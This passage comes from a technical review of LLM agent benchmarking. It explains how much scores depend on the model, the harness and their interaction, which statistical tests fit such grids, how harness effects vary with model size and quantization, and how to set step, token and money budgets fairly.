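| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.0 points |

If new tasks are available, they are a better use of the money than repeated runs. Repeated runs are more useful when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks, such as a company's own test suite. T then drops out of the calculation, and five runs of 100 tasks give a standard error of 1.4 points.

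Repeated runs also show how much of an apparent interaction between model and harness is noise. With only one run per model-harness pair, a low score could come from an unlucky run or from a model that doesn't suit the harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, adds a fourth part to the variance split to measure this noise.

In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the two runs of each cell never differ by more than one point. If task outcomes varied independently, fewer than one task in 100 would have changed its outcome between runs. That is very steady for agents that take up to 50 steps, and other evaluators shouldn't expect the same. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 73.3% to 86.7% on a rerun of the same configuration, a difference of two tasks out of 15. The largest harness effect on any model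 in that test was four tasks.

### Resampling and paired tests

The simple formula covers one gap between two scores. For anything more complicated, such as a variance share or an average over models, an evaluator can use a bootstrap that resamples tasks:

1. Draw n tasks at random from the n in the benchmark, allowing repeats.
2. For each task drawn, keep the results of every model in every harness.
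3. Recalculate the statistic from this new set.
4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 matters because results on the same task are correlated. If a task's description is vague, every model may fail it in every harness, and treating those failures as independent would make the interval too narrow. If several tasks come from one template, the evaluator should draw them as a group.

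The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, not how the results would have differed with three other harnesses. It also tends to overstate variance components whose true values are close to zero, because noise always adds to a variance.

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two success rates on the same tasks. It uses only the tasks on which the results disagree, and checks whether they split more unevenly than coin flips would. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of 100 tasks. A split of 12 to 8, which is a 4-point gap, gives p = 0.50. p falls below 0.05 only when the split reaches 15 to 5, a 10-point gap.

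*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) used this test in a simulated bank, where four open models each handled 156 cases in five harnesses. One harness added a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that could block an action before it ran. Across the four models, 24 cases broke the bank's rules only without the reviewer, and 4 broke them only with it (p < 0.001).

Huyut used Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, to test whether each model did equally well in all five harnesses. The best and worst harnesses differed by 11.5 points for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (p < 0.001) and by 1.9 points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (p = 0.92). A significant result for one model and a non-significant result for the other don't establish that the harness matters more for the first. That requires a test of the interaction between model and harness, which gave p = 0.07, so Huyut calls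 the evidence for a difference suggestive.

Testing many pairs also makes some differences look significant by chance. Five models tested in four harnesses on three benchmarks give 120 pairwise comparisons within harnesses. If no two models really differed, about six of these would fall below p = 0.05. Holm's correction accounts for this by sorting the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and the procedure stops at the first failure.

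The correction reduces statistical power less when the evaluator names a few comparisons in advance. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared their own harness with a rival, Goose, at four model sizes. They registered these four comparisons beforehand, and two remained significant after Holm's correction. They labelled another twelve comparisons descriptive.

### Larger grids

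Three larger studies from 2026 show how much the split varies with the models, harnesses and tasks.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data or repairing a service. A program checks the final files and gives partial credit. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks: TUA-Bench for general terminal use, ALE-CLI for professional work and 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. They also ran Codex and Claude Code with their developers' own models, for 66 configurations in all. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three open coding models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All three studies ran each task once with each combination of model and harness.

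The same split of their published scores gives these variances, in squared points. The first row repeats Zhang and colleagues' grid, and the Li rows cover only the four harnesses that ran every model.

| Grid | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang: SWE-bench Verified | 3 × 3 | 0.6 | 16.7 | 1.8 |
| Yao: all models | 10 × 7 | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 |
| Yao: without the two weakest models | 8 × 7 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
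| Li: TUA-Bench | 5 × 4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Li: ALE-CLI | 5 × 4 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Li: Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 295 | 6 | 33 |
| Zhao: all harnesses | 3 × 6 | 21.7 | 127.2 | 77.6 |
| Zhao: four open-ended harnesses | 3 × 4 | 31.7 | 56.0 | 91.7 |

Noise inflates all of these figures. If results in two cells typically differ on a fifth of tasks, chance would contribute about 5 squared points to the interaction on TUA-Bench, most of the total there. It would contribute about 10 of the 33 on Terminal-Bench 4 and about 6 of the 78 in Zhao and colleagues' full grid.

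**One model can account for most of the interaction between model and harness.** In Yao and colleagues' study, nine of the ten models varied by 5.0 to 9.5 points across harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B varied by 39.2, from 65.1% in OpenCode to 25.9% in Goose. In a sample of its Goose runs, it made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't offer, 68 of them for a file-reading tool. Other models in Goose read files through the shell. Removing Qwen and Gemma, the two weakest models, cuts the interaction from 19.9 to 2.6.

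The smaller figure may still exaggerate how much a user could gain by matching harnesses to models. Yao and colleagues used one set of tasks to pick a harness for each model, then tested those choices on other tasks. Compared with using a single harness for all ten models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points, so matching had more effect on finishing a task completely than on earning partial credit.

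Li and colleagues have good evidence that the harness changes the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, but weaker evidence that it changes which one scores higher. Claude leads by 7.9 points in OpenHands, an open-source harness, but trails by 30.2 points in a minimal harness called PI. This 38-point swing is far too large to attribute to chance. However, the lead in OpenHands consists of five tasks, 36 against 31. Even if Claude solved everything GPT solved and five tasks more, McNemar's test would give p = 0.06, and any other pattern of disagreements would give a higher value.

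Their logs contain possible reasons why models respond differently to the harnesses. PI's shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes can use up the whole run, as happened in 34 runs across two benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical errors, which ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3. Some of the effect comes from provider errors rather than harness design. These errors cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and Li and colleagues counted those runs as failures.

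**Some models swap rank between harnesses by margins that are hard to explain by chance.** Zhao and colleagues report that, on 100 shared tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 63 in OpenHands and GLM-4.7-Flash solved 42. In SWE-agent, another coding harness, Qwen solved 22 and GLM solved 51. Of Qwen's failed runs in SWE-agent, 95% ended in loops, stalls or exhausted budgets.

The harness part is large in this study partly because of which harnesses Zhao and colleagues included. Two of the six, AutoCodeRover and Agentless, guide the model through set phases, and both ran without some of their usual testing steps. Among the four harnesses that let the model choose its own actions, the harness part falls from 127 to 56, and the interaction becomes the largest part. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted some harness limits after seeing very long runs, so these results apply to the configurations they tested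 rather than to the designs in general.

### Studies that find small harness effects

In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five recent models in four harnesses on 100 coding and terminal tasks. They found that accuracy depended mostly on the model and that the harness mainly affected cost, which is almost the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues concluded. Even a harness with no system prompt and only a shell tool did about as well as Claude Code and Codex.

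Park and colleagues' models include Qwen3.8-27B, whose score varied by 39 points in Yao and colleagues' study. The two results are compatible, because both studies used Claude Code and Codex, and Yao and colleagues also found almost no difference between these two for Qwen, which scored 61.7% and 62.4%. The large losses came with Goose and Nanobot, which Park and colleagues didn't test. The four harnesses they did test all gave the model a working shell and let it decide what to do next, which may be all a capable model needs for this kind of task.

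Similar scores on 100 tasks don't prove that two harnesses are equivalent. With q = 0.2, a real difference of several points could be indistinguishable from chance. To show that an effect is small, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct questions with three harnesses, using 60,112 scored answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The benchmarks covered topics such as social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). One harness alternated reasoning with actions, and another used several agents. Each of these two lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the study's chosen margin of 2 points. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts for separate model calls and lowered the score by 7.3 points.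 It often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the model was sometimes answering a different kind of question.

Gringras also reports that the harness explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes. This isn't directly comparable to the 88% in Zhang and colleagues' grid, because Gringras measures variance across single answers, each of which passes or fails, while Zhang and colleagues measure it across nine averages, where most of the variation between single tasks has cancelled out.

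Single outcomes with a success rate of 58.1% have a variance of about 2,430 squared points. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness accounts for 16.67 squared points, or only 0.7% of that variance, but an effect of this size can still move a benchmark score by 10 points.

Gringras's study also found large effects on particular models, even though the average effect was small. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

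Ndzomga's study of eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations finds that a small set of tasks predicts the ranking of agents well even when it predicts their exact scores badly. A short test can therefore replace a long one for ranking agents. But each agent in that ranking is a model together with its harness, so the result doesn't show whether two models keep their order when both move to a new harness.

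*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tests that question more directly by measuring how consistently the same models rank across different harnesses. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research results, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they use live websites. The estimates are imprecise, but their intervals (0.63 to 0.95 and 0.00 to 0.58) don't overlap.

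### When to expect each pattern

The model's share of the variation in scores should be largest when the models differ widely in ability and every harness covers the basics. On Terminal-Bench 4, the average scores of Li and colleagues' models across the four harnesses ranged from 7% to 54%, and no choice of harness could close that gap. Leaderboards that span several generations of models tend to show the same pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that GPT-5 ranges from 33.9% to 49.6% across harnesses on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, while newer models generally score higher. Different teams submitted those results, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

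The harness's share should be largest when the models are close and some harnesses lack something the tasks require, such as a way to run tests or recover from errors. Long tasks give these weaknesses more chances to cause a failure. Both Zhang and colleagues' grid and Zhao and colleagues' full set of six fit these conditions.

A large interaction between model and harness is likely when the harness relies on something only some of the models do, such as setting time limits on commands. These cases are hard to predict from a model's general ability, but they often leave traces in the logs, such as repeated calls to a missing tool or runs that end without any output.

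Someone who has a grid can also estimate how easily a lead might disappear in another harness. If V is the interaction part and M the number of models, the gap between two models typically moves around its average by

√(2 × V × M / (M − 1))

as the harness changes. This comes to 2.4 points for the eight stronger models in Yao and colleagues' study, 9 points for Li and colleagues' models on Terminal-Bench 4, and 15 points for Zhao and colleagues' coding models. These figures include noise, so the true movement is somewhat smaller. A 5-point lead would probably survive most changes of harness in the first group, but it would say little about which model is better in the third.

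## Do small models depend more on the harness than large ones?

The benefit of a good harness could shrink or grow as models get larger. On the compensation view, it should shrink, because the harness does things for a weak model that a strong model can do unaided, such as detecting that a command keeps failing. On the amplification view, it should grow, because only a strong model can make good use of a complex harness with planning steps, long tool lists and subagents (separate model runs that handle parts of the task).

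If H_s is a simple harness and H_c a complex one, the gain for model M is

G(M) = B(M, H_c) − B(M, H_s)

G should fall with model size under compensation and rise under amplification. Some studies instead report a model's range, its best score across harnesses minus its worst. A wide range doesn't prove that a model needs a harness's support, because one of the harnesses may be lowering its score.

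*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives some support to compensation, using bracket-matching problems and Sokoban, a maze-like puzzle game. Student models learned to reproduce the behavior of a teacher model inside a harness. Large enough students matched the teacher and eventually did better, which suggests that a bigger model can learn to do some of what a harness does. But on agent benchmarks a harness also supplies things that no model can replace by learning, such as a working terminal.

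### Five harnesses on very small models

Wang and Huang tested four models small enough to run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Three were Qwen3.5 models, with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, and the fourth was IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion. In each of the 18 tasks, the model had to produce specific files, such as a cleaned data set or a daily usage report. A program checked the files and gave partial credit.

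The five harnesses were very different. Pi is a minimal kit with four tools, mini-swe-agent offers only a shell, and OpenCode and Goose are full products. Wang and Huang wrote the fifth, Mingbird. The table gives average scores out of 100, counting any run that reached its time limit as zero.

| Model | Mingbird | Pi | OpenCode | Goose | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.75B | 66.4 | 17.2 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 1.2 |
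| Qwen3.5 1.9B | 59.3 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 37.2 | 2.9 |
| Granite 4.2 3.7B | 76.2 | 71.4 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4.7B | 96.8 | 89.3 | 63.2 | 71.8 | 15.0 |

Mingbird came first at every size, but the people who built it also wrote the tasks and the scoring program. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the harness as designed for models with one to nine billion parameters. The other harnesses had no such advantage in this comparison, and nobody has repeated it on tasks written by someone else.

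High scores also don't guarantee good work. Two reviewers read a sample of 60 outputs, and both judged the content to be wrong in eight of the 34 that had full marks. The scores are noisy too, as three batches of the same set-up, Mingbird with the 0.75B model, averaged 66.4, 50.3 and 43.1. Mingbird's lead over Goose at that size was steadier, at 50.8 points and then 47.6 in a repeat.

Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 exited normally. Forty of the 85 had no error message in the transcript. An evaluator who treated a normal exit as success would have counted all 85 as successes. Mingbird produced none of the required files in 4 of its 70 runs, compared with 50 of 72 for mini-swe-agent.

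The transcripts contain a clear example of a harness compensating for a small model's weakness. On one task, the 0.75B model in pi tried to list a directory 274 times, and 273 of the commands were identical. Each attempt added another error message until the context window was full. The same model repeated itself in Mingbird, but Mingbird blocked the repeated call and shortened the history, and the run scored 78.6. When Wang and Huang switched off only the rule that blocks repeated calls, Mingbird's average at this size fell by 41.1 points (95% interval 21.8 to 60.8).

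Part of this problem came from the test computer, which ran Windows and had a space in the working folder's name, so Unix-style commands without quotation marks failed. Only Mingbird's prompt specified the platform. Excluding the tasks where this error occurred in OpenCode reduced Mingbird's lead over OpenCode at 0.75B only from 54.6 to 49.4 points. For pi, too few tasks remained to make this comparison.

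Before Mingbird accepts that a task is finished, it runs six checks, for example that the promised files exist. These checks had little measurable effect, although Wang and Huang expected them to matter more than any other feature. They raised the score by 8.0 points at 0.75B, 11.7 at 1.9B and 0.3 at 3.7B, and lowered it by 0.4 at 4.7B, but every interval included zero.

### Three ways to get a false trend with size

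In Wang and Huang's scores, the harness can appear to matter more for larger models, less for larger models, or most for medium-sized ones, depending on the measure. The next table uses the 15 tasks for which they had usable runs from every combination.

| Model | Best minus worst harness | The same without mini-swe-agent | Mingbird minus Goose | Mingbird minus Goose, without tasks both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
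| Qwen3.5 0.75B | 65.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5 1.9B | 60.1 | 28.6 | 24.6 | 28.4 |
| Granite 4.2 3.7B | 79.1 | 79.1 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4.7B | 78.2 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 43.6 |

**A harness that no small model can use makes larger models falsely appear more dependent on the harness.** Mini-swe-agent requires a block of shell code in every reply and ends the run if the model keeps leaving it out. This ended 46 of the 54 Qwen runs, including 16 of 18 at 4.7B. The worst harness score therefore stayed near zero while the best rose with model size, and the gap between them grew from 65.3 to 78.2 points. Without mini-swe-agent, the gap shrank from 53.3 to 31.8 points as model size increased.

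**A scoring ceiling exaggerates the decline in Mingbird's lead over Goose.** Across these 15 tasks, the lead halved between the smallest and largest model. But at 4.7B both got full marks on 6 of the tasks, so those 6 couldn't show a difference. On the tasks that at least one of them failed to complete, the lead fell only from 52.3 to 43.6.

The ceiling has an even stronger effect on Mingbird's lead over the best rival at each size. That lead fell from 46.1 points at 0.75B to 7.1 at 4.7B, a decline too large to attribute to chance. But the best rival changed from Goose to pi, which averaged 89.3 at 4.7B, so no harness could have beaten it there by more than 10.7 points.

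Including Granite, which is from a different model family, creates a false peak in the lead over Goose, which appears to fall, rise and fall again across model sizes. Granite's results don't fit between those of the Qwen models closest to it in size. It scored zero in OpenCode, where the smaller 1.9B Qwen model scored 29.5, yet it did almost as well in pi as in Mingbird.

Among the Qwen models alone, Mingbird's lead over Goose falls by 33 points for each tenfold increase in parameters (95% interval 2.5 to 63.9). This is the study's best evidence for compensation, but it rests on only three sizes. The lead was 50.8 points at 0.75B, 23.1 at 1.9B and 24.5 at 4.7B, so the whole decline came between the two smallest sizes. Wang and Huang conclude that their set of models can't show whether the harness effect grows or shrinks with size, which seems right.

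They also ran a model with 35.5 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token. With this model, Mingbird and Goose both averaged about 95 across the 18 tasks, within a point of each other. The harness may no longer matter at that size, but the tasks were too easy to tell.

### Testing the effect of quantization

The ladder is also flawed because its models ran at different precisions. The two smallest used about 8 bits per weight and the two larger ones about 5, so going from 1.9B to 4.7B increased the parameter count but also lowered the precision.

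Wang and Huang ran Granite at four precisions in both Mingbird and pi. They had predicted that Mingbird's lead over pi would grow as precision fell.

| Bits per weight | Mingbird | Pi | Lead when late runs score zero | Lead when finished files count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 86.0 | 56.8 | 29.2 | 0.4 |
| 4.85 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 32.9 | 2.3 |
| 3.63 | 45.8 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 3.15 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

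The result depends on how runs that reached the time limit are scored. When those runs received zero, the lead shrank at the lowest precisions, which contradicts the prediction. When they were scored on the files they left behind, pi's average at 4.85 bits rose from 49.3 to 85.4, and there was no clear trend. At the two higher precisions, pi lost points mostly because it ran out of time, not because its work was wrong.

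Between 6.50 and 4.85 bits, the model's score fell 7.5 points with pi and 3.8 with Mingbird, so an evaluator can't correct for quantization by adding the same number of points to every score. The test doesn't measure how much quantization distorted the original ladder, because it used only one model, at precisions below 8 bits.

### Repairing software and writing it from scratch

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied much stronger models. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models, with thinking switched off, in mini-swe-agent and the more complex OpenCode. They ordered the models by a published index of coding ability rather than by parameter count. Each family consists of successive releases, which differ in training as well as size, so the comparison tests capability more than size.

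| Benchmark | Task | Gain over mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair issues | In OpenHands, 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qwen | Repair issues | In OpenCode, 6.0 points for Qwen3-Max and 2.7 for Qwen3.7-Max |
| SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek | Repair issues | In OpenCode, little for R1, more for V3 and V3.1, and 0.6 points for V4-Pro |
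| ProgramBench | Rebuild a whole program | In OpenCode, 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro |

On issue repair, the results mostly favor compensation. The SWE-bench Verified figures come from a public leaderboard, so other differences between the submissions may have contributed. Hu and colleagues ran the SWE-bench Pro comparisons themselves, but 300 tasks are too few to establish the trend. If the two harnesses give different results on 20% of tasks, the standard error is about 2.6 points for each model's gain and about 3.7 points for the difference between two models' gains. In the Qwen family, the gain falls from 6.0 to 2.7 points, and this 3.3-point difference is less than one standard error.

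Among the DeepSeek models, the gain from OpenCode is largest in the middle of the range instead of falling steadily as the models get stronger. Hu and colleagues suggest that the weakest model couldn't make use of OpenCode, while the strongest could solve many of the same tasks without it.

The pattern was different on open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent must recreate a program from scratch, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. In a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, where an agent must work out how to use an existing code repository, the benefit first appeared with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each of the 54 tasks is worth almost two points, so it is uncertain exactly which models first benefit.

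Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences between the tasks. Repairing an issue follows a fairly standard routine and usually changes a few functions, and developers may have trained newer models heavily on this kind of task. Rebuilding a program leaves far more decisions to the agent, so a strong model has more opportunities to use the extra tools.

Even the strongest models didn't benefit from every harness feature. When Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-swe-agent one at a time, file tools raised ProgramBench scores by 4.6 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while compressing the history lowered them by 4.9 and 3.9. Knowing that a harness is complex therefore gives little indication of which models it will help.

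### A rejected prediction on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) preregistered the prediction that frontier models would depend less on the harness than mid-tier ones. The study tested five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. In the ReAct harness, one model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The planner-actor-rater harness has separate roles for planning, acting and checking the answer. In the planner-then-executor harness, the model must write a complete plan before it can use any tools.

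The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GAIA's harder Level 2 questions. The last two columns give each model's range across the three harnesses.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Range, Level 2 | Range, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 2.9 |
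| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

On the easier Level 1 questions, the Claude models' ranges narrowed from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. On Level 2, Opus had the widest range, at 28 points. The harness effect clearly differed between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the predicted direction. The evidence that Opus is more sensitive than Haiku is weak, because their ranges differ by less than two points and the intervals overlap almost completely.

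The 28-point effect may also come from the tools. The ReAct harness had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Comparing only those two, whose tools were identical, gives a very different result. On Level 2, Haiku scored 26.2 points higher with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor (95% interval 16.8 to 35.8). The difference was 3.5 points for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, and both intervals included zero. So with the tools held fixed, the weakest Claude model was the most sensitive to the harness, as Starace had originally predicted. Gemini fits this pattern less well, because it scored 10.9 points higher with planner-then-executor.

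A software fault also affected 314 attempts, all by Claude models. Anthropic's service returned an error code that its own software library couldn't read. The fault affected 96 of Opus's 516 Level 2 attempts in the two planning harnesses and none in ReAct. The table leaves those attempts out. Counting them as failures would reduce Opus's range from 27.9 points to 14.0, below Haiku's 20.2. Leaving them out may exaggerate the range, because the fault arose after the harness had removed older material from the context. Such removal is more likely in long attempts, which may involve harder questions.

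Starace ran every model with reasoning switched off to control the cost. A model that already plans while reasoning might gain less from a separate planner, so these effects may not hold when people use the same models normally, with reasoning on.

### Why the studies disagree

The three studies hardly overlap in the models they cover, so "weak" and "strong" mean different things in each. Even the weakest models in Hu and colleagues' study are far larger than Wang and Huang's. At 0.75B, the harness often determines whether a run produces any files. Qwen3.7-Max works with both harnesses, so the comparison measures how much more the complex one adds.

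A score in percentage points also makes the same improvement look different at different levels. Suppose a better harness multiplies every model's odds of success, p / (1 − p), by 2.7. The gains would be:

| Score in the simple harness | Score in the better harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points |

The harness has the same effect on the odds in all three rows, but a researcher could read the first two as amplification and the last two as compensation. The same constant effect can produce a hump like DeepSeek's. It can also produce a difference between easy and hard tasks, since a strong model may score near the ceiling on the easy tasks and in the middle of the scale on the hard ones.

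*LongHarness Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning over long texts, illustrates how much the starting point matters. It compares each model's score when answering directly, without a harness, with its score using the best harness for that model. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 60% to 68%. Qwen had much more room to improve, so its larger gain is weaker evidence for compensation than it seems. Starting scores don't fully explain the gains, though, because Gemini 3.8 Flash started at 10% and gained only 15 points, while GLM-5.3 started at 9.5% and gained 33. Choosing the best of several harnesses also inflates all the gains somewhat.

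The skills a harness requires of the model may matter more than the harness's complexity. Mingbird's repeat blocking protects a model from repeating calls without requiring any new skill, which would explain why the 0.75B model did so much better with it. Writing a complete plan before seeing any results requires the model to predict what it will find, which would explain why Haiku did worse when it had to plan in advance. On Level 1, planner-then-executor scored 22.5 points below ReAct with Haiku and almost the same as ReAct with Opus. This explanation fits the data, but none of the three studies set out to test it.

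Size alone doesn't identify the models that depend most on the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), OpenCode trailed Claude Code and mini-swe-agent by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led with another model. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Capability*, tested two models listed at 2 billion parameters with three versions of a prompt. Gemma 4 E2B solved 91.7% of the tasks with all three. Qwen3.5 2B solved none with the shortest prompt, 58.3% with the medium one and 4.2% with the longest. Each combination of model and prompt had only 24 runs, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance.

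Very small models seem more likely to fail completely when a harness requires something they can't do. Beyond that, the evidence doesn't support a general rule about whether small or large models depend more on the harness. An evaluator shouldn't assume that a large model's score is unaffected by the harness, or that a more elaborate harness will close the gap between a small model and a large one.

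### Building a fair size ladder

A fair comparison of model sizes starts with one model family, preferably a single release of it. Adding just one model from another family creates the same problem as Granite did. To draw a conclusion about models in general, an evaluator needs a full range of sizes from a second family too, so that each family has its own trend.

Even within a model family, scores don't always rise with size. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests to control household devices. Qwen3.5 2B got 62.1% right and Qwen3.5 4B got 50.9%, partly because the 4B model did nothing on 72.7% of the requests that called for action. With only two or three sizes, one such result can create or hide a trend, so a comparison within a family needs at least four sizes.

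The models should also share a chat template, a parser and a tool interface. Even a shared parser can miss most of a small model's calls and few of a large one's, as happened with Qwen2.5-Instruct. Evaluators should also check how often models of each size call their tools, because a change of wording reduced tool use more in the smaller Qwen3 models.

All models should run at the same number of bits and be quantized by the same method. Kasnesis and colleagues ran all their local models at 4 bits, but Google had trained the Gemma models to tolerate quantization, while the Qwen models were quantized only after training. Their comparison between the families therefore reflects differences in both the models and the quantization method. If the largest model fits in memory only at a lower precision, the evaluator can run one of the smaller models at both precisions in every harness to see whether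 the change affects the comparison.

Evaluators should choose harnesses that all the models can operate. A few trial runs at the smallest size would have exposed mini-swe-agent's problem with the Qwen models. An evaluator who wants to keep such a harness because people use it in practice should report its results in a separate column and leave them out of the trend calculation.

The tasks must be neither too hard for the small model nor too easy for the large one. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two sets of terminal tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 21.6% and failed 44% of the tasks in all 32 attempts. On OpenThoughts-TBLite, a set that suits smaller models better, it averaged 42.0% and failed 15% of the tasks every time. The much larger GLM-5.2 averaged 72.8% on the easier set, so it still had room to improve. An evaluator should choose tasks using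 trial runs that don't count towards the final scores. Otherwise, tasks that a model solved or failed by luck will distort the selection.

A ladder that measures how the harness effect changes with size also needs many tasks. If two harnesses disagree on a share q of n tasks, the difference between two models' gains has a standard error of about

√(2q / n)

With q = 0.2, a study needs about 600 tasks before the 95% interval around a 5-point change in the gain excludes zero. With 18 tasks, Wang and Huang could not reliably detect even a gap between two harnesses at one model size unless it reached 22 to 39 points.

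Finally, the evaluator should count format failures separately from task failures. Cho's results show how much this can change the interpretation. Cho's three conditions differed only in how much of the procedure the prompt specified. The table gives numbers out of 24 tasks.

| Model and prompt | Solved | Format failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, short | 23 | 1 | 0 |
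| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medium | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, long | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, short | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, medium | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, long | 1 | 8 | 15 |

A reply in the wrong format may still contain the right answer. With perfect formatting, a model would therefore solve at least as many tasks as it did, and at most that number plus its format failures. For Gemini with the medium prompt, this range is 14 to 24, so formatting could account for the entire drop from 23. For Qwen3.5 2B with the long prompt, the range is 1 to 9, so formatting can't fully explain the drop from the 14 it solved with the medium prompt. Most of the model's other failures came from changing a file that the task didn't allow it to change.

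## Which budgets should be equal when models differ in size?

Every benchmark run needs a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. The same limit can stop a small model far more often than a large one, or the other way round. The table lists tendencies, most of which have exceptions.

| What the evaluator caps | An equal cap tends to favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Large models | Small models waste more steps, and their steps being cheaper earns them nothing |
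| Total tokens | Often large models | They often need fewer tokens, and each one takes more computation |
| Tokens per reply | Models that reason briefly, of any size | Long reasoning can use up the reply before the model calls a tool |
| Reasoning effort | Neither | "High" means a different amount of reasoning for each model |
| Context window | Models that read little before acting | Failed commands and long outputs fill the window |
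| Wall-clock time | Small models, on the same hardware | They write faster |
| Money | Small models, until their scores stop rising | The same sum buys them more steps |
| Hardware | Small models, if it has to run the model | A large model may not fit in memory without quantization |

An evaluator who wants to know what the models can do should set caps high enough that they rarely end a run. Someone choosing a model for a product should cap money or time, because those will limit the product.

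### Steps and tokens

A step cap can change how models rank. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents on 3D scenes, rescored its runs at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Raising the limit from 10 to 150 increased overall scores by 12.0 to 27.7 points, and the ranking of the configurations changed within that range.

A token cap favours whichever model needs fewer tokens, even though it looks fairer. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), the large model needed fewer tokens and had a success rate 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points higher than the small one. At the same price per token, the large model would have cost about as little as the small one. The gap in token use can be wide. The Terminal-Bench team reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its version 4.0 leaderboard run, while the higher-tier Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

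With equal token budgets, a model with more active parameters can still use more computation. If computation were capped equally instead, a model with 8 billion active parameters could use about four times as many tokens as one with 32 billion.

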